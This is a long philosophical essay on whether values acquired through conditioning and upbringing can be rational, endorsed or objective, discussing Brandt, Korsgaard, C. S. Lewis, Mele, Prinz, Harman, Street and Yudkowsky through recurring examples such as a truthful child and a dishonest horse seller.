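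According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the information includes the accepted science of the day, other facts for which there is public evidence, and the principles of logic. Nobody may use praise, blame, moral language or their own prestige to influence the process. Brandt excluded these because they could bring in someone else's values, and he wanted only facts and logic to affect the outcome.

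Brandt based his account of how this would work on the psychology of conditioning. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, lists three ways Brandt thought we could unlearn a desire. The first is to pair its object with something unpleasant, and the second is to stop pairing the object with the pleasant thing that made us want it. The third, which matters most for Brandt's argument, is to remind ourselves how the object differs from the things it resembles.

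He thought four kinds of desire were likely to fail the test. Some depend on false beliefs, as when a son wants to become a stockbroker because he wrongly thinks his parents care more about his financial security than his happiness. Others come from the surrounding culture rather than experience, such as a distaste for a satisfying job because it has low prestige. A person may also generalise from an untypical case, and dislike all dogs because one bit her. Finally, severe childhood deprivation may leave an exaggerated desire, so that someone who grew up poor never feels she has enough money.

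Piper also describes people who cannot bear to relax because they associate play with their parents' disapproval or punishment. Suppose a father punished his son for playing, and the son, now forty, gives play a value of −1. He avoids it, so he never finds out that nobody would punish him any more. Under Brandt's test, he repeatedly and vividly reminds himself, without having to play, that the punishments came from his father, that his father is dead, and that his friends play cards every week and nothing bad happens. If each reminder affects him as much as an unpunished game would, and he learns at a rate of 0.3, then after ten reminders the value is −1 × 0.7¹⁰, or about −0.03, so by that test his aversion was irrational.

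The truthful child could put her dislike of lying through the same process. If the dislike came only from the scoldings, it would fade as his aversion did. But some of the facts she has to dwell on are about what lies do to people, and those might sustain her dislike or even strengthen it. The test then seems to separate the values Mill wanted to separate, without relying on a theory of which feelings are natural.

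The calculation assumes that thinking about a fact affects us as much as an experience would, which is doubtful. Piper suggests that a man who thinks about his childhood poverty may want wealth more than ever, because he is proud of having escaped it. As Sennett points out, many of the therapies Brandt relied on as evidence also used relaxation or hypnosis, so we do not know how much thinking about the facts would achieve without them.

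### What survival shows

Brandt admitted that people might learn some desires so firmly and so early that no amount of information would remove them. By his definition, these desires are rational. Sennett objects that a man who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends would then have a rational desire to drink if no fact could remove it.

The result is even stranger for values that come from training. Mill thought that early and constant reward and punishment could make an association unbreakable. If the father in the example had been harsher and started sooner, his son's fear of play might have survived every reminder, and Brandt would have had to call it rational. A test of whether conditioning has misled someone should not be easier to pass when the conditioning is more thorough.

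Piper traces the problem to an ambiguity about why a desire survives when a person faces the facts. It might survive because she sees that it is reasonable, or only because it is too entrenched to change. Brandt counts both kinds of desire as rational because he wanted a test that assumes nothing about which desires are good. He also treats information as relevant only if it affects the desire. So if medical research on the liver does not affect the drinker's desire, it counts as irrelevant, and he cannot be accused of ignoring it.

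As a remedy, Sennett suggests that we might add a third category. Desires would be rational only if facts would create or strengthen them, irrational if facts would alter them, and non-rational if facts would make no difference. The drinker's craving would then be non-rational, which is an improvement. But facts can also strengthen desires we do not admire. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard discusses an honest official who might give in to bribery if he dwelt vividly enough on what the money would buy, though he would not have discovered that his honesty was a mistake.

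Thinking vividly about facts can destroy harmless desires too. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) imagines a diner who wants tripe but would lose his appetite if he thought hard about where it comes from. In another of his examples, you want to spend your life with someone, but you would lose that desire if you knew every thought that person had ever had. You will never know all those thoughts, so it is hard to see why this gives you a reason to leave.

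Velleman raises a further difficulty about vividness. The same fact can be presented as a statistic, a photograph or a story, and each may move us differently, so a desire could survive the statistic but not the photograph. Someone has to choose how to present the fact, and the fact doesn't determine which presentation to use. Loeb (1995) thinks that all theories of this type fail for a more general reason. We expect informed desires to be better, but the theories describe only the desires that information would cause us to have.

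Brandt worried that his test might classify too many desires as irrational. A woman's love for her mother presumably owes something to early associations with food and warmth, and she could remind herself that her mother and a warm meal are different things. If a desire were irrational whenever such reminders could conceivably weaken it, then almost every liking we have learned would be irrational, including a liking for Christmas carols. He answered that a desire is irrational only if reminders *would* actually weaken it. Piper replies that this distinction isn't real, because Brandt is still describing something that has not happened. That seems too quick, since a wine glass would break if it fell on a stone floor, while a steel cup only conceivably would. But she is right that Brandt would often have to wait for evidence before he could call a desire rational, whereas he wanted to argue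 in advance that benevolence is rational.

Hubin thinks we should ask whether someone should keep a desire once she knows the facts, not whether she would. A woman who wants shares in a company only to make money should lose that desire if the company is about to collapse. But Hubin also describes someone who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps even when she isn't thirsty. On his view, a desire like this, for something for its own sake, gives her a reason to act, however she acquired it and whether or not she would lose it on learning the facts.

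If Hubin is right, learning about her upbringing doesn't by itself take away the truthful child's reason to be honest, because she has that reason for as long as she cares about honesty. But the apprentice's love of stealing gives him a reason in the same way, and so does Caligula's love of torture. Hubin claims only that each has some reason, which other reasons might outweigh. The child may still want to know whether her concern for honesty deserves its influence over her, and she can't learn that from the fact that she has it.

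### Korsgaard's normative question

Christine Korsgaard puts the child's question at the centre of ethics in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her "normative question" is what justifies the claims morality makes on us, which is different from why we feel those claims. People ask the normative question most urgently when morality demands something terrible of them.

Korsgaard illustrates the difference with a theory on which we have moral instincts because they help to preserve the species. The theory might fully explain why a man feels that he must give up his life for others. But if he believed it, he might ask why he should die to preserve the species, and the theory would give him no further reason. Korsgaard therefore thinks that an adequate account of morality has to be transparent, meaning that we could know exactly what morality is and why it moves us, and still believe that we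 are justified in acting on it. Similarly, an explanation of a child's honesty in terms of prediction errors and learning rates could be accurate and still give the child no reason to be honest.

Korsgaard's answer starts from our ability to step back from our impulses. A hungry dog sees food and eats it, but a person who notices she is about to lie can stop and ask whether her wish to lie is really a reason to. On Korsgaard's account, an impulse gives us a reason if we can endorse it when we reflect on it.

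Endorsing a desire is something a person does, so it differs from the desire's survival. The drinker's craving may survive everything he knows about his liver, even though he condemns the craving. If so, it passes Brandt's test but fails Korsgaard's. Conversely, you could lose a desire to spend your life with someone because you learned a few of their thoughts, and still judge that the desire had been good.

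What we can endorse depends on how we see ourselves. Korsgaard uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a friend or a parent. If the child thinks of herself as someone her friends can rely on, deceiving them would mean giving up part of that identity, which is why she feels she must not.

In the same volume, the philosopher G. A. Cohen replied with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He can reflect on the code, endorse it, and feel bound to kill when it requires him to. Korsgaard conceded that his obligation is real in a sense, but she thought he would have to give up the role if he reflected further. She argued that he can value being a Mafioso only because he values himself as a human being, a creature who needs reasons to act, and that he must then value humanity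 in other people too, including the man he is supposed to kill.

The last step is the hardest, because someone like Caligula might value his own power to choose and be indifferent to everyone else's. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like meanings in Wittgenstein's account of language, cannot be private to one person, so if my humanity is a reason for me, it must be one for you. But this shows at most that other people can understand my reasons. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to help.

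### Judging training with trained judgement

The apprentice cannot endorse or reject his love of stealing without some standard to judge it by. He might ask whether stealing is clever or loyal, but the gang rewarded cleverness and loyalty too. To examine those standards, he will need others. He can continue forever, stop at a standard he has not examined, or return to one he has already used. His teachers may even have trained him to reflect, perhaps by praising him when he thought before he spoke.

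Mill's story is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that people trained to reflect can come to reject other parts of their training. The people who trained him to want reform also trained him to analyse, and he believed that the habit of analysis undid the desire for reform. Similarly, a gang that wants clever thieves has to teach the boy to notice when someone is deceiving him, and he may one day notice that the gang is deceiving him. But reflection can be free of the trainers' control and still be inaccurate. By his own account, Mill's analysis wore away his concern for other people along with his vanity, and there was no sign that it helped him tell good values from bad ones.

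Coherentists about justification think we don't need a standard outside all our training. Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can never rebuild it from scratch in dry dock, but they can replace any plank while standing on the others. John Rawls similarly described moral thinking as going back and forth between our judgements about cases and our general principles, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit together. When the truthful child realises that her rule against lying would betray her friend to a violent man, she can use her concern for her friend to correct the rule. Later she may use her ideas about honesty to correct how she treats her friends.

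A sceptic will say that people who start with different values will end with different values, even if each person revises them until they are consistent. A boy raised in a sect can make his values consistent too. He might start with a few doubts about obedience and end with none, because dropping the doubts was a smaller change than giving up obedience.

The coherentist can reply that our beliefs can't meet the sceptic's standard either. We check memories against other memories and against written records, and reading those records also relies on memory. This is a fair reply, but experience corrects memory in a way that it may not correct values. Someone who misremembers where the stairs end will soon trip. Railton's account suggests that people get some feedback of this sort about what is good for themselves, and much less about what they owe to others.

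The dispute depends on whether reflection, when it is itself a product of training, can catch mistaken values that came from the rest of the training. Suppose someone's upbringing gave her 100 values, 60 correct and 40 mistaken, and also trained her to reflect on them. If she endorses 90% of each group on reflection, she keeps 54 correct values and 36 mistaken ones. The proportion of correct values is still 60%, so reflecting has not helped. If she instead endorses 90% of the correct values but only half of the mistaken ones, she keeps 54 correct values and 20 mistaken ones, and about 73% of what remains is correct.

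No one can measure these rates without first deciding which values are mistaken, and the sceptic is right that we would have to use our own values to do that. For the same reason, the sceptic cannot show that reflection never helps, only that the child has no guarantee it will. She still has to decide whether to own up about the vase, and she cannot settle that with a theory of how she came to care about honesty. She can only weigh the reasons for and against owning up, and check any that seem doubtful against the others.

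### The Conditioners

The results of Brandt's and Korsgaard's tests do not depend on who did the training or why. C. S. Lewis thought the trainers mattered a great deal. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagines a future in which a few people, the Conditioners, know enough science to give the next generation whatever conscience they please.

Lewis contrasts the Conditioners with traditional teachers, who passed on a morality they believed bound them as well. He thought the great moral traditions share a core of truths, which he called the Tao, after the Chinese word for the Way. He compares the old teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Since the Conditioners regard conscience as something they manufacture, they cannot consult their own to decide which values to instill. They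 have only their impulses, which depend on such things as heredity and digestion. So Lewis argues that when human beings finally seem to have conquered nature, natural impulses will be deciding what everyone values.

The truthful child's parents are teachers of the old kind if they want her to be honest because they think everyone, including themselves, should be. But Lewis's argument applies to fewer people than he suggests. Someone who knows how to produce a conscience can still follow her own. A mother who has read all of Skinner can still praise her daughter's honesty because she thinks honesty matters. Lewis would answer that this mother has not stepped outside the Tao. In that case, his argument applies only to people who have given up every value, and they would be dangerous parents even if they knew nothing about conditioning.

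Skinner replied to Lewis in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. He said that science is abolishing only "autonomous man", an inner agent whom we credit with whatever behaviour we cannot yet explain. He welcomed this, and said that actual human beings would remain. He also thought that conditioning was unavoidable, because parents, employers and advertisers already control what people do and will go on conditioning them badly if nobody plans it.

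Skinner answered the question of who would control the controllers by arguing that control runs in both directions. An experimenter shapes a pigeon's behaviour, but the pigeon's behaviour also influences how he designs his apparatus. Children likewise train their parents. Skinner wanted controllers to be members of the group they control, so that they would have to live with the results.

This advice is sensible and fits Railton's point that moral norms go wrong where some people have much more power than others. Still, the pigeon did not decide to run the experiment. And Lewis was asking what could make one choice of values better than another for people with the power to choose. Skinner's answer was the survival of the culture, which Lewis could regard as one more impulse.

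How far to trust a value can depend on why the trainers rewarded it, as with the multiplication tables. If a company runs a school and rewards honesty because dishonest clerks cost it money, a pupil who finds this out has some reason to check whether she is too honest with her employer and not honest enough with its customers. She may also resent what the company did to her.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele describes a more extreme case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are philosophers in the same university. Ann works extremely hard because she came, over many years and by her own reflection, to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests and works less. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, and when she reflects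 on her new life, she endorses it completely.

Mele thinks Ann lives by these values autonomously and Beth does not. The two women now care about the same things and reflect in the same way, so the difference in autonomy has to come from their histories. Ann could examine and revise her values as they developed. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do this and left her with values she is practically unable to give up.

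Harry Frankfurt thinks that how a person came to have a desire is irrelevant to whether she acts on it freely. She acts freely if she wants the desire to move her and identifies with it. An unwilling addict isn't free in this sense, because he takes the drug while wishing he weren't moved by his craving. Beth is free because she identifies with the desires she acts on. Frankfurt points out that nobody creates herself from nothing. Genes, parents and accidents made Ann what she is, and in his view it should not matter that another person did the same for Beth.

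He is right that none of us chose what we started with. But Beth already had a life and the ability to decide whether to change it, and the dean kept her from using that ability. A small child has hardly any such ability yet, so her parents' praise bypasses very little. Whether her honesty becomes her own in Mele's sense probably depends on what happens later, especially on whether she gets to question it. If her parents had followed Mill's advice and made it unbreakable before she could think about it, her position would be closer to Beth's.

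Beth is a problem for Korsgaard's test because she endorses the values the brainwashers gave her. We could require that a person still endorse her values after she learns how she got them, but Beth might well do so. She could be furious with the dean and still think, as Ann does, that nothing is more worthwhile than philosophy.

Beth could also be right. If philosophy deserves the devotion that Ann gives it, whatever anyone thinks, then Beth's new view of philosophy is correct, even though she owes it to the dean. If values are only weakly objective, the brainwashers have changed what Beth has most reason to do as well as what she believes about it. Before the brainwashing, her own judgements gave her good reason to go home at six and work in her garden. Afterwards, they support staying in the office. We might say that the old Beth's judgements still count, but her upbringing had shaped those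 too, and it is hard to say why the earlier influence should take priority.

Suppose the brainwashers also gave Beth a scruple against exaggerating her results, simply because Ann has one. A third colleague has decided, after years of independent thought, that exaggeration is harmless. His view is his own in a way that Beth's is not, but if exaggeration wrongs the people who rely on the results, he is mistaken and she is correct. When Beth learns what the dean did, she has good reason to re-examine her scruple, but to do that she will need to look at what happens to people who trust exaggerated results.

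## Values that are objective but hold only for some

Beth can be right about exaggeration and her colleague mistaken only if the same standard applies to both of them. Moral relativists would question whether it does, because they think a moral belief can be correct for one person while the opposite belief is correct for another.

Suppose the truthful child grows up in a village where parents praise honesty and scold lies. In a village across the river, parents praise successful lies and laugh at anyone who believes them. Years later, a man from across the river sells her a lame horse and swears that it is sound. She thinks he has wronged her, and he thinks he has made a clever sale. Each would probably have held the other's view after the other's upbringing, but this does not by itself show that neither view is objective.

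### From conditioning to relativism

The philosopher Prinz, in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, reaches a conclusion of this kind. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Moral values differ enormously between cultures.
2. Children acquire their basic values through emotional conditioning, and reasoning can only extend those values to new cases.
3. Nothing else, such as God, human nature or reason, makes one set of values correct for everyone.
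4. So there is no single true morality.

For step 1, he cites the anthropologist Peggy Reeves Sanday, who found evidence of cannibalism in 34% of the cultures in one sample, and research finding that over 80% of culturally independent societies permit polygamy. These figures show that people don't all accept the same values, but not whether anyone's values are mistaken. The cannibalism figure is also about what people did, which they may not have approved of.

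Objectivists can appeal to different circumstances, as they did against Mackie, and say that Inuit families who killed infants did so because food was scarce. Prinz asks why, in that case, we send money to Oxfam instead of killing destitute children. But we can feed those children, and a starving family could not feed its own, so the same concern for children might explain both choices. Slavery is a better example for Prinz, because even if slaveholders believed their slaves were less intelligent, few would have enslaved their less intelligent neighbours.

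Prinz agrees with Mackie that moral disagreement differs from scientific disagreement because better instruments do not settle it. He says that Western slavery ended because of the industrial revolution, and that more people live in de facto slavery today than at the height of the Atlantic slave trade. The second claim is weak evidence about moral beliefs, since the world's population is now several times larger and slaveholders mostly have to hide what they do. The industrial revolution may explain why societies could afford to give up slavery without explaining why so many people had come to condemn it.

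For step 2, Prinz describes how parents threaten to spank a child, send her to her room or refuse to play with her to make her feel bad about what she did. He also cites a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which 80% of American students said that sex between adult siblings is wrong even if they use contraception and nobody is harmed. This suggests that people often judge by feeling and look for reasons afterwards. But a judgment may be correct even if the person making it can't explain why, as with the judgment that 7 × 8 is 56.

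Prinz agrees that the first two steps are not enough to prove relativism, so his argument depends mostly on step 3, which he defends only briefly. Believers disagree about what God commands, but this could mean that God's wishes are hard to discover. Innate values evolved to suit small bands of hunter-gatherers, and he sees no reason to abide by them now. He compares reason to a wine expert, who can tell you that a wine balances tannin and acid but can't make you find it delicious by telling you so. Someone who accepts Korsgaard's argument would disagree, because Korsgaard thinks that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity.

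Velleman is more cautious in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*. He observes that people live by incompatible norms and that nobody has shown any set of norms to be valid for everyone. He says this should make us wonder whether there could be several moralities, each valid locally, though it does not prove there is no universal morality.

Even if Prinz's argument succeeds, it rules out less than his conclusion may suggest. He defines objectivism as the view that one true morality binds everyone, so he is denying that values hold for every agent. He accepts that any values we trained into people would be true for those people. On Prinz's view, some weak objectivity survives, because the horse seller can still misapply his values or hold values that contradict one another. But the seller's basic values cannot be mistaken, because acquiring them makes them correct for him. He has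 a reason to listen to the buyer only if she appeals to something he already cares about.

### How a fact can be relational and objective

Chocolate is food for people and poison for dogs. Both absorb theobromine, a chemical in cocoa, but dogs break it down much more slowly, so a dose that is harmless to a person can kill a dog. Whether chocolate is nourishing depends on who eats it, but not on anyone's opinion. A dog that loves chocolate is in just as much danger as one that doesn't. The claim that chocolate poisons dogs is about dogs, but it is true for everybody, including people who can eat chocolate safely.

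A fact can hold only for some creatures and still be objective, even in the strong sense, since how fast a dog breaks down theobromine doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. An upbringing can also help create such a fact. Young koalas eat a special kind of droppings from their mothers, which gives them microbes that help them digest eucalyptus. The leaves are really food for a young koala, even though they nourish it partly because of what its mother fed it.

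Honesty may be good for people in a similar way. If everyone needs to be able to trust others, as Railton's account of interests might suggest, then the village across the river could be wrong about what is good for it. Suppose half the horses there are lame, and a buyer can't tell which. A sound horse is worth 100 to him and a lame one 20, so he will pay at most 60 for a horse that might be either. An owner who values his sound horse at 80 will keep it. Buyers soon realise only lame horses are for sale and offer 20. Among honest people, the same owner could have sold his horse for 90, leaving both sides better off by 10. If the villagers think their custom makes them rich, they are mistaken, and they have a reason to listen to the woman from across the river, who has seen a market that works.

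Training might also change what is good for the villagers. They may enjoy outwitting one another so much that honest trade would bore them, and deceit might then suit them better than it suits her. That difference would be objective, just as it is objective that one person needs more sleep than another.

Whether a leaf nourishes a koala depends only on the koala and the leaf, but the seller's lie also affects the buyer, who ends up with a lame horse. Even if deceit were as good for the seller as eucalyptus is for a koala, it would not follow that he may deceive her.

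### Right and wrong relative to a framework

Gilbert Harman's relativism is directly about what people may do. According to Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, an act is wrong only in relation to a moral framework, just as an object moves only in relation to some background. A woman sitting on a train is still in relation to her seat and moving quickly in relation to the fields. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lessons from Einstein on Ethics* (2005) describes this as diversity without disagreement. She says she is sitting still, someone beside the track says she is moving quickly, and neither would do research to find out who is correct.

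Similarly, when the buyer says "He wronged me", Harman would take her to mean that the seller's act was wrong relative to her framework. The seller denies that it was wrong relative to his own. Both can be right, but either could also be wrong. The seller would be wrong, for example, if his village forbids swearing a false oath and he has forgotten, so his claim is at least weakly objective.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman says that different people can be subject to different *ultimate* demands. Under the definition in *Summary* (2015), a difference in demands is ultimate only if no further demand on both people explains it by their different situations. British drivers must keep left and French drivers must keep right, but this isn't an example of relativism because both must follow the local traffic rules.

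The two villages may be like this. Across the river, everyone may know that a seller's oath means nothing, as everyone at a poker table knows that players bluff. Perhaps people in both villages are subject to a demand not to betray trust they have invited. If so, sellers across the river do nothing wrong when they lie to one another, but this seller did wrong when he lied to a stranger who believed him. His training would explain why he failed to notice. Relativists need moral differences that can't be explained this way.

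Stephen Stich raises another problem in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*. As he understands Harman, frameworks themselves are neither true nor false. But on some theories of truth, calling a sentence true only asserts it again. Anyone whose framework includes "It is wrong to kill animals for food" would then have to call that sentence true, and so could not be a relativist. Harman replies that this rule doesn't work for relative claims. When Jack says "I am sick", the truth of his remark doesn't depend on whether Harman is sick.

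The reply is good if "wrong" works like "I". But two people who say "I am sick" and "I am not sick" know that they aren't contradicting each other, while the buyer and the seller think that they are. Harman can answer that people made correct judgements about motion before they understood that it was relative, because they were responding to some obvious background such as the ground. He thinks we should likewise count moral absolutists' judgements as true relative to their own frameworks. Mackie would be less generous and say that these judgements are all false because absolutists claim too much.

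Harman and Thomson (1996) debate relativism in a co-written book. Harman compares moral disagreements to disagreements about what to pay for a house, where no answer is correct in advance except relative to some framework. Thomson thinks some moral disagreements are more like a disagreement about whether the house has a ghost, where anyone who believes in the ghost is mistaken even if no argument would persuade them. She rejects the case against moral objectivity and thinks we can find the correct answers to some moral questions.

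Each comparison seems to fit some cases. How much a grown woman owes her parents is a little like a price, while it is hard to believe that the question of whether someone may torture a prisoner for fun has no answer in advance. But if every framework we know condemns such torture, we would feel equally certain that it is wrong whether Thomson or Harman was right.

In an earlier book, Thomson claimed that some moral judgements are necessary truths. *The Necessity of Moral Judgments* objects that this premise is no use against people who deny that moral judgements are true or false. The premise doesn't seem to refute relativism either, because a relativist who judges by her own framework can condemn torture for fun in every possible world, even those where everyone learned to admire it.

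Harman's account also limits what the buyer can demand. He defines a framework as applying to someone only if that person has strong reasons to adhere to it. If the seller has no such reasons to follow the buyer's framework, she can judge him by it, but it doesn't apply to him, and he has no reason to heed her.

Harman uses a story about Martians to test whether his students accept this connection between wrongness and reasons. The Martians are invulnerable, do not care about human beings, and have no reason to refrain from harming us. Some students say that it would not be wrong of them to harm us. Others say that it would, but take this back when Harman reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group insists that the Martians must have a moral reason to refrain. Harman takes only the third answer as strong evidence that a student is not a relativist. He leaves out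 a fourth answer, that the Martians would be acting wrongly even though they have no reason to refrain. Railton, or Foot in 1972, could give this answer without being a relativist in Harman's sense.

### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street explains what gives the seller reasons. On her view, called Humean constructivism after David Hume, someone has a reason to do something if this follows from their own values together with the ordinary facts. Hopster's account of Laura and the bluefin tuna is based on this view.

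On this account, the standard comes from what it is to value something. Suppose the seller says he wants above all to reach the market by noon, and knows that only the ferry will get him there, but says he has no reason at all to take it. We would suspect he doesn't really want to get there, or hasn't put the two thoughts together. Valuing an end partly means seeing a reason to take the necessary means, so nobody has to impose this requirement on him from outside.

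He could therefore be wrong about the horse. Suppose his daughter once bought useless medicine from an apothecary, and he still thinks the apothecary should not have hidden what she needed to know. If this commits him to thinking the same about people who sell horses, he had a reason to mention the lameness, whatever his village praises. The woman he cheated could point this out, and he would have a reason to listen to her. But if he admires the apothecary's skill and would willingly risk being cheated by other sellers, he may not be making a mistake. People who start with different values can have different reasons even after both have reflected perfectly.

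Schwartz and Velasco (2019) think it is unclear what kind of theory constructivism is, mainly because constructivists haven't said clearly what words like "reason" and "ought" mean. Stich makes a similar complaint about Harman. If "He has no reason to stop" only means that stopping does not follow from the seller's values, the buyer can agree and still think the seller ought to stop.

The hardest case for Street is the perfectly coherent Caligula, who on her account has reason to torture people and no reason to stop. She accepts this in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to another imaginary person, who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, and Street thinks that if he is perfectly coherent, he has no reason not to.

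Part of her defence is that such people would be much stranger than we imagine. Actual tyrants want admiration and company, and they resent being treated as they treat others, so most probably have reasons to stop. A Caligula without these traits seems more like a visitor from another planet than a cruel man. He would also be hard to produce by training, since children seem to be born disliking other people's distress.

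Street also separates moral reasons from reasons overall. A commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) explains that Street seems to think we should set aside our intuitions about what counts as a strictly moral reason, because moral reasons may differ from reasons overall. We could then still call Caligula's acts immoral, but we could not say he has any reason to care that they are.

This makes her conclusion easier to accept but morality less important. If someone can have a moral reason that gives him no reason overall, then moral reasons resemble the rules of the club that Foot's member is leaving tomorrow. Caligula's strangeness doesn't solve this problem, since being tortured by a visitor from another planet would be just as bad.

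In a later talk, Street looked for a way people might have reasons to help one another without objective values. The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between "Me" and "Not Me"* reports that she drew on meditative traditions that emphasise how thin the separation between oneself and others is. If the separation is an illusion, Caligula may be making a factual mistake when he treats his victims' pain as no concern of his. But correcting the mistake would presumably give him a reason to stop only if he cared about his own pain, and a coherent enough Caligula might not.

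### Whether a moral demand can lapse

Someone who recommends chocolate takes back the recommendation when she learns that it is for a dog. But a buyer who complains about a seller does not take back her complaint when she learns how his parents raised him. Many philosophers conclude that a demand is not a moral one if it lapses for people who were trained differently. *Varieties of Objectivity* (Kantymir 2016) gives the example of people who say that black lives matter. They mean that everyone, whatever their attitudes, has a reason to treat black people in a certain way, not only that these lives matter to the speakers themselves.

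According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantians trace moral obligations to our nature as rational agents. They would therefore say that the seller's upbringing makes no difference to his obligations. His parents gave him unusual desires, but he can still reason, so on this view he has the same obligations as the buyer. These obligations are universal, though they may not be stance-independent, since they depend on what rational agents must accept.

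Robust realists believe in stance-independent moral truths, so they can accept both strong objectivity and universality. In an example Kantymir describes, Derek Parfit thinks everyone has a reason not to smoke because smoking is likely to shorten their life, even someone who doesn't care about living long. Parfit could likewise say that the victims' agony gives Caligula a reason to stop, even if that reason doesn't follow from anything Caligula values. If there are stance-independent moral truths, each village also has a reason to listen to the other, because either could have learned something the other missed.

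A relativist can accept that people mean to make demands on everyone. People may once have meant that things move absolutely, and they were wrong. If a moral demand must by definition bind everyone, there may be no moral demands, as Mackie thought. To rule this out, the universalist has to show that everyone has the reasons in question, which is much harder than showing that we talk as if they do. Korsgaard's argument does not clearly show that someone who values their own humanity must also value other people's. Kantymir thinks that Street fails to explain the authority of moral claims, but also finds Parfit's appeal to intuitions of self-evident truths unconvincing.

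The universalist's worry is still serious for values that come from training. Suppose a slaveholder raises his son so carefully that nothing the boy cares about counts against owning people. Most real slaveholders were less consistent and had some values that did count against it. But on Street's account, this son has no reason to free anyone. His father has relieved him of an obligation to people who had no say in his upbringing, and could do so only by training him more thoroughly than other fathers train their sons. By contrast, nobody minds when a mother koala changes what nourishes her young, because no one else has a claim that depends on it.

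Street can reply that the father has not changed anyone else's reasons. The slaves have every reason to resist his son, and the rest of us have every reason to help them. That is true, and in practice it may matter more than anything we could say to the son. But the slaves also claim that the son owes them their freedom. On Street's account, he might have no reason to free them until someone changed what he cares about.

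## Whether "good" refers to what our training taught us to value

The slaveholder's training can free his son from an obligation only if what the son ought to do depends on what the son values. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, denies that it does. He thinks "good" refers to the things we value, such as life, truth and happiness, and not to the property of being valued by us. The father can change what his son wants, and even what his son calls "good", but the slaves will still suffer as much and have as little control over their lives. On Yudkowsky's view, facts like these make slavery bad.

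Someone who takes this view can accept step 2 of the sceptical argument and still reject step 3, because lying would have been no better even if the truthful child's parents had taught her to admire it.

### A word for a long list

An earlier essay in the same series, *The Meaning of Right*, starts with a machine for saving children. A train is heading for a child on the tracks. Pressing a button pulls a string, the string flips a switch, and the switch stops the train. The machine starts from the outcome in which the child lives, then works backwards, attaching the same label to the switch, the string and the button. It then does whatever has the label. We could call the label "should", but it means only "leads to the child living".

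People label actions too, but Yudkowsky thinks our label stands for a far longer list of considerations, including whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and whether justice was done. Nobody could write out the whole list. The list also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so a person can be wrong about what is right even when she knows all the ordinary facts.

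Yudkowsky says that "right" works like a one-place function, G(act), which applies one fixed list of values, so G(lying) stays the same however anyone was raised. A two-place function, V(act, person), applies that person's values to the act, so V(lying, the child) would be different if her parents had praised lies. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, he says, he might kill them, but it would not be right, because "right" does not mean "whatever I want at the time".

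The child's word "wrong" would behave in the same way.

| Who says "lying is wrong" | About lies in our world | About lies in a world where parents praise them |
|---|---|---|
| The child as her parents raised her | True | True |
| The same child, raised to admire lies | False | False |

The two answers in each row are the same because neither speaker is talking about anyone's upbringing. The rows differ because a different upbringing would have given her word another meaning. Similarly, if English speakers had used "eight" to mean seven, their sentence "A week has eight days" would have been true, but a week would still have been seven days long.

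Yudkowsky uses the same idea to answer Moore's open question. If "good" stands for the list, asking why happiness is good is like asking why 4 = 4, since happiness is on the list. The question feels open because we use the list without being able to inspect it. This reply is reasonable, but it works best for things that nearly everyone values. The pilgrim who wants to be thirsty seems to be asking a real question when he asks whether comfort is good.

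### The calculator

A calculator shows 5 when someone enters 2 + 3 because of how its transistors are arranged. With different wiring it might have shown 6, but 2 + 3 would still have been 5, and nobody would mention transistors to prove it.

Yudkowsky used this example to explain how a moral judgement differs from a personal preference. A reader had pointed out that the two seem alike. To persuade a friend to order rocky road ice cream instead of almond praline, you would tell her that the rocky road contains walnuts. You wouldn't need to add that she likes walnuts, just as you wouldn't mention anyone's values when arguing that a child should be saved.

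Yudkowsky answered that we can find the hidden premise by imagining that the preference changed. If your friend came to like almonds more than walnuts, it would be right for her to choose the praline. So her liking for walnuts was part of what justified her original choice, even if no one mentioned it. He calls this a justificational dependence, as opposed to a merely causal one.

The truthful child can likewise ask what would have been right if her parents had taught her differently. If they had taught her to eat with her fingers, doing so would have been fine, and she would probably say so. If they had taught her to admire lies, her friends would still have been deceived, and she would probably say that deceiving them would still have been wrong. Her training explains why she judges that lying is wrong, but it isn't part of her reason for thinking so.

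This distinction is useful because the sceptic sometimes writes as if a person who learned a value from praise must hold it *for the sake of* praise, or on her parents' authority. However, the test shows only what the child treats as a reason. A boy would pass it as easily as she does if his school had punished him for writing with his left hand until he sincerely thought that doing so was wrong, and would be wrong even if every school allowed it.

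The calculator is also better placed than the child because people meant addition by "+" before anyone built it, so if it shows 6 we can say that it got the sum wrong. The child's training affected her answer to a question about right and wrong and, if Yudkowsky is correct about what such words mean, also helped to settle which question she was asking. He accepts this, and says that there is "no final answer apart from a starting question".

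### Whether this makes values objective

In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky summed up his position as "My metaethics is real and objective, just not universal." A commenter called Roko objected that objectivists think moral truths do not depend on anyone's beliefs or feelings. Yudkowsky replied that whether someone has dragged a child off the train tracks does not depend on anyone's beliefs or feelings either, and that this is the kind of thing he means by "good".

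Roko objected that Yudkowsky had written down his own beliefs and feelings, treated them as a thing in the world, and then claimed objectivity for them. Someone who started with different beliefs would have done the same with those. He also complained that the theory defines about six billion rightnesses, one for each person then alive.

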